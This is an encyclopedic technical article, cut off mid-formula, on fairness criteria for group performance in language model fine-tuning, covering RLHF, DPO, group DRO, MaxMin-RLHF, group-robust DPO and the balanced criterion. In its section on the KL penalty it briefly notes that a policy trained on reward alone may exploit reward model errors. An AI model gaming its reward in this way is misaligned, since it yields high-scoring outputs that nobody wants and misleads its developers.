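# Fairness criteria for group performance in model training: max-min, balanced, and uniform improvement over a reference policy

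## Groups, scores and the reference policy in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, developers adapt a language model already trained on a large body of text for uses such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. The resulting model serves many kinds of users and tasks, but rarely all of them equally well. Fairness criteria for group performance are rules for choosing among the models that training could produce when different models suit different groups of users or tasks. The usual rule is to choose the model with the best average performance. Other rules are based on the worst-served group's performance, the gap between groups, or how much each group's performance has improved since fine-tuning began.

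### What counts as a group

A group is any set of inputs or users that developers score separately, such as the speakers of a language, the people of a country, or questions about chemistry.

Sometimes groups share the same prompts but want different answers. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds such a case from mathematics questions. Correctness makes up 20% of a response's score for both groups, but the other 80% is conciseness for the majority and elaboration, meaning detailed, step-by-step explanation, for the minority. A two-line answer that scores well with the majority therefore scores badly with the minority, and improving the model's arithmetic does not remove the conflict. These preferences are artificial, but other datasets record real disagreement. The dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes 2,582 prompts, each with judgments from at least ten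 people. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) takes its groups from an opinion survey, treating Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan as five groups that often answer the same question differently.

Task domains differ from groups that share prompts, because each domain has its own. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained one model on three kinds of puzzle: Countdown (combine given integers to reach a target), Zebra puzzles (work out from clues who has which property) and ARC (infer a rule from three examples and apply it to a fourth). The prompt reveals the group, so a model could in principle handle each task in the way that suits it best. The tasks still compete for training effort and for parameters, since an update for one task may make the model worse at another. Developers can make shared prompts more like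 separate ones by adding the group's name, as the 2024 paper does, but this only works where the model is allowed to know who is asking.

### How developers score a group

A group score is a model's average performance on one group, where higher is better. A group loss is also an average over one group, but lower is better. For puzzles, the natural score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For preferences, accuracy is the share of response pairs that the model ranks as the group does. Reward is a number that a checking program or a second model assigns to each response, averaged over the group's prompts. Win rate is how often a judge prefers one model's response to another model's response to the same prompt. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and compared the fine-tuned model with the model it started from, so a 50% win rate meant no improvement.

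Accuracy measures a model's level of performance, while a win rate against the starting model measures change. Which one is used can determine whether a result looks good. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) measures how often a model's top answer matches a group's most common answer, before and after fine-tuning on preferences. Every group's score rose, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened on every axis of comparison, including politics and education.

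### The reference policy and the KL penalty

A policy is a model seen as a rule that assigns a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$, to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed model that fine-tuning starts from and that developers measure change against.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on good example responses, and the result usually becomes the reference policy. People then compare pairs of its responses, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give each response a score $r(x,y)$. Finally the developers look for the policy that solves

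$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

with the KL term, like the reward, averaged over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. To compute it here, draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for each, and average. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as the new policy puts weight on responses that were unlikely under the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of that movement.

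Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy because the reward model is only an estimate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors and produce high-scoring responses that nobody wants. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it also keeps responses varied.

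The objective has an exact solution, which shows what the penalty does to individual responses:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and B earns one point more reward. With $\beta = 1$, B rises only to 23%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rises above 99.9%. This has a consequence for groups: if the answers a group likes are rare under the reference policy, they stay rare unless the reward for them is large or the penalty weak.

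Researchers disagree about how strong the penalty should be. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, says that different domains benefit from different strengths and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent projects that improved performance by dropping the penalty. But *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often ends in incoherent text. If the best $\beta$ differs between domains, a single $\beta$ suits some groups better than others even before anyone chooses a fairness criterion.

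Even without the penalty, the starting model can still serve as the baseline for measuring improvement, as long as that baseline stays fixed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes an iterative version of its method that replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round, and a gain over the previous round's model is not necessarily a gain over the original one.

### Direct preference optimisation

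Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express reward through the policy: a response's reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times likelier the optimal policy makes it than the reference policy does, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. They then assumed, with the widely used Bradley–Terry model, that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons:

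$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. In each comparison, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the person preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ the one they rejected (the loser). $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. $s(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of response $y$ from its value under the reference policy, and $\beta$ is the same constant as in the KL penalty. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the winner's log-probability by more than the loser's. Averaging over only one group's comparisons gives that group's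 loss.

A group's DPO loss tracks how far the model has moved towards the group's preferences since training began, but it is a poor measure of how well the model serves the group. Before the first training step, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $s$ is zero for every response and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss is the same whether the model already gives a group's favoured answers nine times out of ten or almost never. To measure how well the model served each group, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) also counted how often it gave the winner a higher probability than the loser. By that measure, two of their five countries were behind before preference training began.

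### A different "group" in GRPO

The abbreviation GRPO refers to two methods in this literature. One is group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its "group" is a batch of responses to a single question (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs), not a set of users or domains. The method scores each response, subtracts the batch's average reward, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and makes the better-than-average responses more likely. The other GRPO, from the 2024 paper by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, does concern groups of users. The name "group-robust DPO" distinguishes it from the first.

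GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. When all the responses to a question are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A task the model has mastered can therefore look the same in the GRPO objective as one it consistently fails. For this reason Ramesh and colleagues, in *Multi-Task GRPO*, use each task's actual reward to judge which tasks are behind.

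### Why the average tilts towards large groups

The ordinary objective, whether reward or DPO loss, is an average over all the data, so each group counts in proportion to its share. With a 90:10 split, take a change to the model that gains the majority 2 points and costs the minority 10:

$$0.9 \times (+2) + 0.1 \times (-10) = +0.8.$$

Training on the average favors this change because the average rises. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the same weighting arises when a reward model learns from pooled comparisons. The model converges on a mixture of the groups' preferences, each weighted by the group's share of the data. If everyone in a 90% majority prefers answer A and everyone in the minority prefers B, 90% of the pooled comparisons favor A, and the reward model scores A higher for everyone.

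They tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposed preferences. They trained a single reward model on both groups' comparisons and measured how often it ranked new pairs as each group would.

| Majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

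Most of the drop in the minority group's score has already occurred when the training ratio reaches 2:1. At higher ratios, the minority's score keeps falling and the majority's does not improve. An average weighted by the training shares would hide this drop, because it is 68.9% at 10:1 and 68.6% for the evenly mixed data.

The policies trained on these reward models followed the same pattern. At a 10:1 ratio, across three pairs of opposed tastes, the majority's win rate against the starting model was 54% to 56% and the minority's was 45% to 46%, so the minority would have been better off without the fine-tuning. Each figure comes from GPT-4's judgments on only 50 prompts, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the minority's win rate was below 50% for all three pairs.

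Giving every group equal weight, whatever its size, keeps larger groups from counting for more in the average, but a large gain in one group can still offset stagnation in another. In the puzzle experiments of *Multi-Task GRPO*, the baseline methods that weighted the three tasks equally still focused training on Countdown after the model was already good at it, while Zebra or ARC lagged.

### Reachable scores and the Pareto frontier

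Each model that training could produce gives two groups a pair of scores. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) defines the set of these reachable outcomes in terms of group losses, but scores work equally well. If the set contains models with scores (80, 45), (70, 60) and (65, 55), nobody has a reason to pick (65, 55), because (70, 60) is better for both groups. Switching between (80, 45) and (70, 60) helps one group and hurts the other. The Pareto frontier consists of outcomes like these two, in which no group can gain unless another loses.

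The shape of the reachable set depends on the model's inputs. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) prove that when an algorithm can use its inputs in any way, and group identity is one of them, the reachable set for two groups is a rectangle. Both groups can then have their best outcome at once, so the frontier is a single corner. Language models fall short of this ideal because their groups share parameters and a limited training run. Still, the result suggests that the hardest conflicts will come from shared prompts that don't indicate the user's group.

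Maximising an average lands on the frontier too, and the weights determine where. With 90:10 weights (80, 45) wins, at 76.5 against 69. With equal weights (70, 60) wins, at 65 against 62.5. The objection to the average is therefore about which efficient outcome it selects. Efficiency cannot settle that choice, and as Han and colleagues point out, it cannot rank the fairness criteria that select efficient outcomes either. The criteria differ in what they ask of the scores:

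- The max-min criterion chooses the model whose lowest group score is highest.
- The balanced criterion chooses a model whose group scores are equal, or differ by no more than a set amount.
- The uniform improvement criterion chooses a model that improves every group over the reference policy by the same relative amount, as large as possible.

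## The max-min criterion and how it is optimised

Of the outcomes (80, 45), (70, 60) and (65, 55), the max-min criterion picks (70, 60), because the worse-served group scores 60 there and at most 55 elsewhere. Training usually works with losses, so the rule becomes a minimisation. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), the criterion asks for

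$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

Group size does not affect the max-min criterion, so the score of a minority with 10% of the data determines its value whenever that minority is the worst-served group. Scores above the minimum have no effect either, so (60, 60) and (90, 60) are equally good under the criterion, although the second is better for one group and worse for nobody. A common fix is to break ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on.

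### From Rawls to a training objective

The max-min criterion comes from John Rawls's difference principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) traces the reasoning to the statistician Abraham Wald's rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is best. By this rule, people who could end up in any position would judge a society by its least well-off member. The difference principle therefore permits inequalities as long as they benefit the worst off. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that the principle concerns the absolute level of the worst off, not the gap between groups, which separates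 it from much of the work on algorithmic fairness. Max-min likewise ranks group scores of (90, 60) above (59, 59).

But Rawls was writing about social institutions. According to the reference entry *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, the principles apply to the basic structure of society, and the one containing the difference principle applies mainly to the economy and civil society. Equal basic liberties take precedence over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* adds that the difference principle is not an adequate guide to compensation and care for people with serious disabilities. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that researchers who borrow principles meant for the basic structure have not shown that those principles govern individual actions, such as training a model.

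The objection seems right as far as it goes. The lowest-scoring group may be specialists who ask hard chemistry questions, and they need not be disadvantaged in any sense that mattered to Rawls. If the groups are types of puzzle, there is no worst-off person. Rawls's argument has also been disputed as a theory of morality. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that the maximin rule is an unsuitable basis for morality, and held that people behind the veil should maximise average welfare instead. So max-min training needs a separate justification, and rewriting the problem as a game provides one.

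### A game over the group weights

Give each group a weight $q_g$, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. The largest group loss then equals the largest weighted average that any choice of weights can produce:

$$\max_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

If two groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, equal weights give an average loss of 0.7, and putting all the weight on the first group gives 0.9, the highest possible value. The max-min problem is therefore a game in which one player chooses the model to minimise the weighted loss and an imaginary adversary chooses the weights to maximise it.

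*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats the weights as the mix of groups that might use the model after training. If the worst group's loss is 0.6, the average loss cannot exceed 0.6 for any mix. Developers who do not know who will use their model have a reason to want that guarantee, whether or not they accept Rawls's argument.

The adversary gains by moving weight from a group with a lower loss to one with a higher loss. At equilibrium, therefore, all groups with positive weight have the same loss, and any group with a lower loss has zero weight. This is why max-min often equalises losses among the worst-served groups, although equality is not part of the objective.

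Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, the max-min model also optimises an ordinary weighted average of the groups, with suitable fixed weights. Convex means that a straight line between two points on the loss's graph never dips below the graph. Finding those weights still means solving the game. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them there may be no fixed weights that give the max-min model. Suppose that training can produce only three models, with scores (90, 30), (55, 55) and (30, 90). Max-min picks the middle one. No weighted average does, because the middle model always averages 55, while with weight $w$ on the first group the outer two average $30 + 60w$ and $90 - 60w$, and the larger of these is never below 60. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which the max-min model has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and training with any fixed weights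 gives 1.0.

### Group DRO step by step

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights and the model together. The version by Sagawa and colleagues starts with equal weights and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with all groups equally likely, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is the step size for the weights.
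3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.5 and weights of 0.5 each, the step size is 1, and, for simplicity, both weights are updated at once. The first group's weight becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.9} \approx 1.23$ and the second's becomes $0.5 \times e^{0.5} \approx 0.82$. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.60 and 0.40, so the next model update counts the first group's loss about 1.5 times as heavily as the second's.

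If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.69 and 0.31 after a second update, and 0.98 and 0.02 after ten. The weights reflect accumulated loss, so a group that has been behind for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after it catches up. A smaller step size slows these changes. At 0.01, the first update moves the weights only to 0.501 and 0.499.

Another method trains at each step only on the group that is currently worst. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this type unstable in some settings, so they adjust the group weights gradually instead, which adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. However, in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) prove that a method that focuses on the worst group also reaches the max-min solution when the loss is convex. They measure each group's loss on a fixed comparison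 sample, draw a fresh example from the group with the highest loss and take one step on it.

### What the convergence results cover

The error of group DRO is the amount by which the final model's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest worst-group loss any parameters could achieve. Sagawa and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the expected error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The constant grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, bounded and not too steep, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex region. Under similar conditions, Abernethy and colleagues obtain the same rate for their blunt method and a faster rate, $1/T$, for a variant that passes over all the data at every step.

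These conditions can hold for logistic regression but not for a full neural network. The main difficulty is that the guarantee applies to the average of all the parameter settings that training passes through. Training can oscillate, with the model improving on one group, the adversary shifting weight to another, and the model swinging back. When the loss is convex, averaging over these swings is safe because the loss of the average setting is no higher than the average of the losses. But averaging the parameters of two good neural networks can produce a bad one. Developers normally keep the last setting rather than the average anyway, and Abernethy and colleagues say that their method has no guarantees for neural networks.

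Even when the optimisation succeeds, the groups can still differ widely on new examples. A network large enough to fit every training example has almost no training loss on any group, so ordinary training already satisfies the max-min criterion on the training data. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed strong regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly, before it reliably helped the worst group. They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $C$ is a constant that developers tune. This adds $C/10$ to the loss of a group with 100 examples but only $C/100$ to that of a group with 10,000, which directs more training to the groups most likely to do worse on new data than in training.

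### MaxMin-RLHF

Preference data add a complication, since a dataset of comparisons may not record which group each person belongs to. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, infers the groups while it learns a separate reward model for each. It uses expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between sorting the data and fitting models to the sorted parts:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group. The developers decide how many groups there are.
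2. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's recorded choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat the assignment and the refitting until they stop changing much.

With a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, the policy should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

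The groups share the same prompts, so the KL penalty is the same for all of them, and the group with the lowest reward also has the lowest penalised reward. In each round the algorithm finds this group and, as in the blunt approach, updates the policy to improve that group's reward alone. It does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

Finding the lowest reward requires the reward models to share a zero point, which preference comparisons do not provide. Adding 3 to every output of one reward model leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. For example, if two groups average rewards of 1 and 2, adding 3 to the first group's rewards makes the second group look worse off. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by assuming that every reward model gives the same average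 reward to a fixed baseline policy. If that baseline is the reference policy, the group with the lowest reward is the one that has gained least since fine-tuning began.

### The theorem about a single reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. They define a group's alignment gap as the KL-penalised reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus what it gets from a policy trained on one pooled reward model. Both terms are measured by the group's own reward. The theorem gives a positive lower bound on this gap for at least one group.

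The argument starts from the fact that pooling averages preferences. Suppose 90% of people belong to a majority that prefers response A to response B with probability 0.8, and the other 10% to a minority that prefers A with probability 0.3. The pooled probability is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75$, which is 0.05 from the majority's preference and 0.45 from the minority's. With two groups, each group's distance from the pool is the distance between the groups multiplied by the *other* group's share. The remaining steps of the proof are that different preferences need different rewards and that different rewards have different optimal policies, so the pooled policy falls short of a group's own optimum.

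The bound that comes out is

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\varepsilon^2\,(1-w_u)^2 .$$

Here $w_u$ is the group's share of the data, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between group $u$ and some other group, minus the largest distance between that other group and any of the rest. $D$ limits the size of the features that describe a response, $\lambda$ measures how well those features distinguish responses, and $L$ is larger when the policy may give some responses very low probability. The published formula has $\varepsilon(1-w_u)$ without the squares, but the preceding line of the proof squares the quantity this term comes from, so the squares belong in the result. The proof also drops the normalising constants $Z(x)$ when it converts policies into rewards. The formula is a safer guide to what the gap depends on than to its size. The bound is larger for a group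 with unusual preferences or a small share of the data, and when the KL penalty is weak, because the policy then follows the pooled reward further.

The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in fixed, bounded features, and that the supply of comparisons is unlimited. It also assumes that every response has at least some minimum probability and that a single group lies furthest from the others. This group is the theorem's "minority", whatever its size.

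The result supports max-min less than it may seem to. It compares a shared policy with one tailored to a single group, and when groups want different answers to the same prompt, no shared policy, including the max-min policy, can match every group's tailored policy. If the policy can take any form, the max-min policy is also optimal for a single reward, the average of the groups' rewards under the adversary's equilibrium weights. Such a policy can choose between responses at random, which provides the intermediate trade-offs that were missing in the three-model example. Pooling hurts the minority mostly by weighting people by headcount, and less by using a single reward.

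### Group-robust DPO

Group-robust DPO, the 2024 method of Ramesh and colleagues, does without reward models. It requires data that record each person's group, adds the group's name to the prompt, and looks for the policy whose highest group DPO loss is as low as possible. Out of $N$ comparisons, let $N_g$ come from group $g$. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a group with probability $N_g/N$ and draw one of its comparisons.
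2. Compute the DPO loss $\ell$ on the comparison and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta N \ell / N_g}$.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the comparison's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight and by $N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ cancels the effect of group size. With a 90:10 split, a majority comparison counts about 1.1 times and a minority comparison, which comes up less often, counts 10 times. The published listing defines $\ell$ without the minus sign of the DPO loss. Implemented as written, the method would lower the weights of the groups that are doing worst. The accompanying proof assumes a loss that is never negative, so the minus sign is clearly intended.

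How strongly a comparison affects the model depends on its group's weight and on $\sigma(r(y_l) - r(y_w))$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the policy. The second factor is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it confidently ranks it correctly. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes the model still makes for groups with higher loss. But every group's DPO loss starts at the same value, so the weights separate only once some groups' losses fall faster than others'.

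Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $O(T^{-1/2})$, the same rate as for group DRO and under similar conditions. Those conditions hold in one practical case, when developers fine-tune only the last layer of a language model. The rest of the network supplies fixed features $\phi$, and the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\langle \phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l),\,\theta\rangle\big)$ is convex in the last layer's parameters $\theta$. The result does not cover fine-tuning the whole model, and it applies to the average of the parameter settings, whereas the algorithm returns the last one.

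The same weighting works with other losses. When a dataset contains each comparison only once, DPO can push the preferred response towards certainty, however strong the KL penalty is. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also use identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO takes the change in the preferred response's log-probability, subtracts the change in the rejected response's, and penalises the squared distance between the result and a finite target, $1/(2\beta)$. If only the last layer is trainable and the group weights are fixed, the best parameters can be computed exactly with a weighted regression formula.

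Ramesh and colleagues prove in a lemma that if the prompt names the group and the policy can take any form, the policy that maximises ordinary KL-penalised reward also solves the max-min problem. The frontier again has a single corner, so robust training can help only where groups compete for parameters, data or training time. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

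### When one group absorbs the training

Some groups have a high loss that no model can reduce. Suppose group A's loss stays at 0.9 however the model is trained, while group B's could fall from 0.5 to 0.1. B's improvement would not change the max-min objective, because the highest loss is 0.9 either way. The weight updates also shift training away from B. With a step size of 1 and the gap between the two losses unchanged at 0.4, B's weight falls to 0.03% after 20 updates, and B's loss stops falling long before it reaches 0.1.

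Preference data can easily contain a group like A. If a group's members split evenly over which of two responses is better, no model can bring the average DPO loss on that comparison below $\log 2$, about 0.69. The floor is 0.61 for a 70:30 split and zero for a unanimous group. Group-robust DPO would therefore keep raising the weight of a divided group even after the model had learned its preferences perfectly. The survey experiment by Ramesh and colleagues does not test this, because they removed the disagreement within each country by always making its most popular answer the winner.

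Abernethy and colleagues raise the problem themselves and propose a remedy. Before each step, flip a biased coin. With probability $a$, draw the example from the whole population, and otherwise draw it from the worst group. Ramesh and colleagues suggest an explicit mixture of the two objectives:

$$a \sum_g \mu_g L_g(\theta) \;+\; (1-a)\,\max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the $\mu_g$ are fixed weights. If these are the groups' population shares, the two proposals have the same objective. Either way, a group's effective weight is $a\mu_g + (1-a)q_g$, so it never drops below $a\mu_g$. With two equal groups and $a = 0.5$, group B keeps at least a quarter of the weight however large A's loss is.

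This keeps B's training going, but in the example A still ends up with three quarters of the weight, even though it cannot benefit from more training. The mixture does not distinguish a neglected group from one whose loss is already as low as it can be. Separating them requires comparing each group's loss with something other than zero, such as its best attainable loss or its loss under the reference policy.

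### The cost to the average

Even when max-min helps the worst group, it can lower another group's performance by much more. It ranks (70, 60) above (95, 59), although one group gives up 25 points so that the other can gain one. A supporter can reply that the group giving up points was better served to begin with and still is, but this defence is harder to sustain the more points that group gives up for each point gained. Abernethy and colleagues guarantee an improvement only for the group with the highest loss, and in their experiments on small datasets the other groups' losses typically rose. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the objective may be too conservative.

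A mixed objective lets developers choose how to trade the average score against the minimum, by adding $a$ times the average to $1-a$ times the minimum. With equal group weights, scores of (95, 59) beat (70, 60) when $a$ exceeds 0.08. With 90:10 weights, (80, 45) beats (70, 60) only when $a$ exceeds 0.67. A small $a$ is therefore enough to rule out the most extreme cases of one group losing a lot so that the worst-served group can gain a little, while keeping most of the worst-served group's protection. The right value is a matter of judgment, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning to future work.

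Xiong and Singh go from the average to the minimum by another route, the power mean

$$M_p(z) = \Big(\sum_i \mu_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are non-negative scores and the weights $\mu_i$ sum to one. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary weighted average. Low scores count for more as $p$ falls, and in the limit of $p = -\infty$ only the lowest counts. Xiong and Singh mostly apply it to objectives such as harmlessness and humour, but the mathematics is the same if each score belongs to a group. With 90:10 weights, the two efficient outcomes from before compare as follows:

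| $p$ | Mean of (80, 45) | Mean of (70, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 76.5 | 69.0 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 75.5 | 68.9 |
| −3 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
| −5 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 45.0 | 60.0 |

The preference changes between $p = -3$ and $p = -5$, so with such unequal weights the majority's preferred model can still rank first even when $p$ is strongly negative.

Xiong and Singh set a required level $c$ for this mean rather than maximising it directly. Their target set contains every combination of scores whose power mean is at least $c$. For $p = -\infty$, that means every score is at least $c$. Training then reduces the distance between the policy's scores and the target set. In each round, the algorithm finds the nearest point of the set, uses the direction towards it as weights on the rewards, and solves an ordinary weighted-average problem. If each score must reach 60 and the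 current scores are (50, 40), the nearest point is (60, 60), the shortfalls are 10 and 20, and the weights are one third and two thirds. If the scores were (80, 45), all the weight would go to the second group. Each round takes little compute in practice, because combining policies already trained for each reward separately solves the weighted problem without further training.

Target sets also deal better with a group that cannot improve. If the second group is stuck at 40, raising the first from 50 to 60 still shortens the distance, from 22.4 to 20, whereas pure max-min counts no gain because the minimum is unchanged. But $c$ is hard to choose, because nobody knows $c^*$, the highest minimum that any policy can reach, before training. Developers have to supply $c$ themselves or find it by trial. Xiong and Singh prove that, with $m$ rewards, the policy closest to the target set for $p =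 -\infty$ has a minimum of at least $c^* - (\sqrt{m}+1)\,|c^*-c|$. For two groups, misjudging $c^*$ by one point can therefore leave the worst-served group up to 2.4 points below $c^*$. In the two tests that Xiong and Singh ran against MaxMin-RLHF, each method achieved the higher minimum once.

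## The balanced criterion and the levelling-down objection

The balanced criterion depends on the differences between group scores, not their levels. The outcomes (80, 45), (70, 60) and (65, 55) have gaps of 35, 10 and 10 points, so a rule that limits the gap to 10 points excludes only the first. The rule does not rank the other two, although (70, 60) is better for both groups. Developers therefore combine balance with a second aim, usually the highest average score. The main objection to the criterion concerns cases where these two aims conflict.

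### Equality, caps and penalties

The strictest version requires exactly equal scores. In practice nobody can verify this, because two groups that a model serves equally well, at about 70% accuracy, will typically differ by around two points on tests of 1,000 questions each. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, note that exact equality is often infeasible anyway, and instead cap the largest gap:

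$$\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i,j}\,|q_i(\theta) - q_j(\theta)| \le \tau,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $q_i$ is the score of group $i$ and $\tau$ is the largest gap allowed. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so they compare every group with one fixed group, which leaves nine comparisons. The price is a looser guarantee. If each group is within 5 points of the fixed one, two of the others can still be 10 points apart.

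A third version has no cap and subtracts a penalty from the average, such as $c$ times the variance of the group scores. Large gaps can remain if $c$ is small, but a large $c$ can lead developers to reject a model that is better for every group. For example, (90, 62) has an average of 76 and a variance of 196, while (60, 60) has an average of 60 and no variance, so (60, 60) ranks higher under the penalised objective once $c$ exceeds about 0.08.

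With more than two groups, the largest gap and the spread can also lead to different conclusions. Scores of (60, 60, 60, 40) and (60, 60, 40, 40) have the same largest gap but standard deviations of 8.7 and 10. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for this reason among others.

### Equal scores, selection rates and error rates

Much of the research on balance concerns classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, where equality can mean several things. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. Equalised odds requires the same error rates, which means that the model must catch the same share of true positives (its recall) and raise the same share of false alarms. Neither is the same as equal accuracy. Suppose a screening model examines 100 patients from each of two groups, and half of each group is ill:

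| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Share of all patients flagged | 30% | 70% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it misses two in five ill patients in group A and none in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that in such a case one group receives too little treatment and the other too much. Equal error rates do not guarantee equal selection rates either. If half of one group and a tenth of another are ill, a model that makes no errors flags 50% of the first group and 10% of the second.

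The same thing happens in trained models. Choi and colleagues constrained the gap in selection rates on a task of predicting employment from US survey records. That gap fell from 3.7 points to 0.7, but the gap in error rates stayed at 11 points.

### A multiplier that rises while the gap is too large

The standard way to enforce a cap is to charge the model for exceeding it and to raise the charge until the model complies. Suppose group A is the better served of two groups, with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$. Training maximises

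$$\tfrac12(s_A + s_B) - \lambda\,(s_A - s_B - \tau),$$

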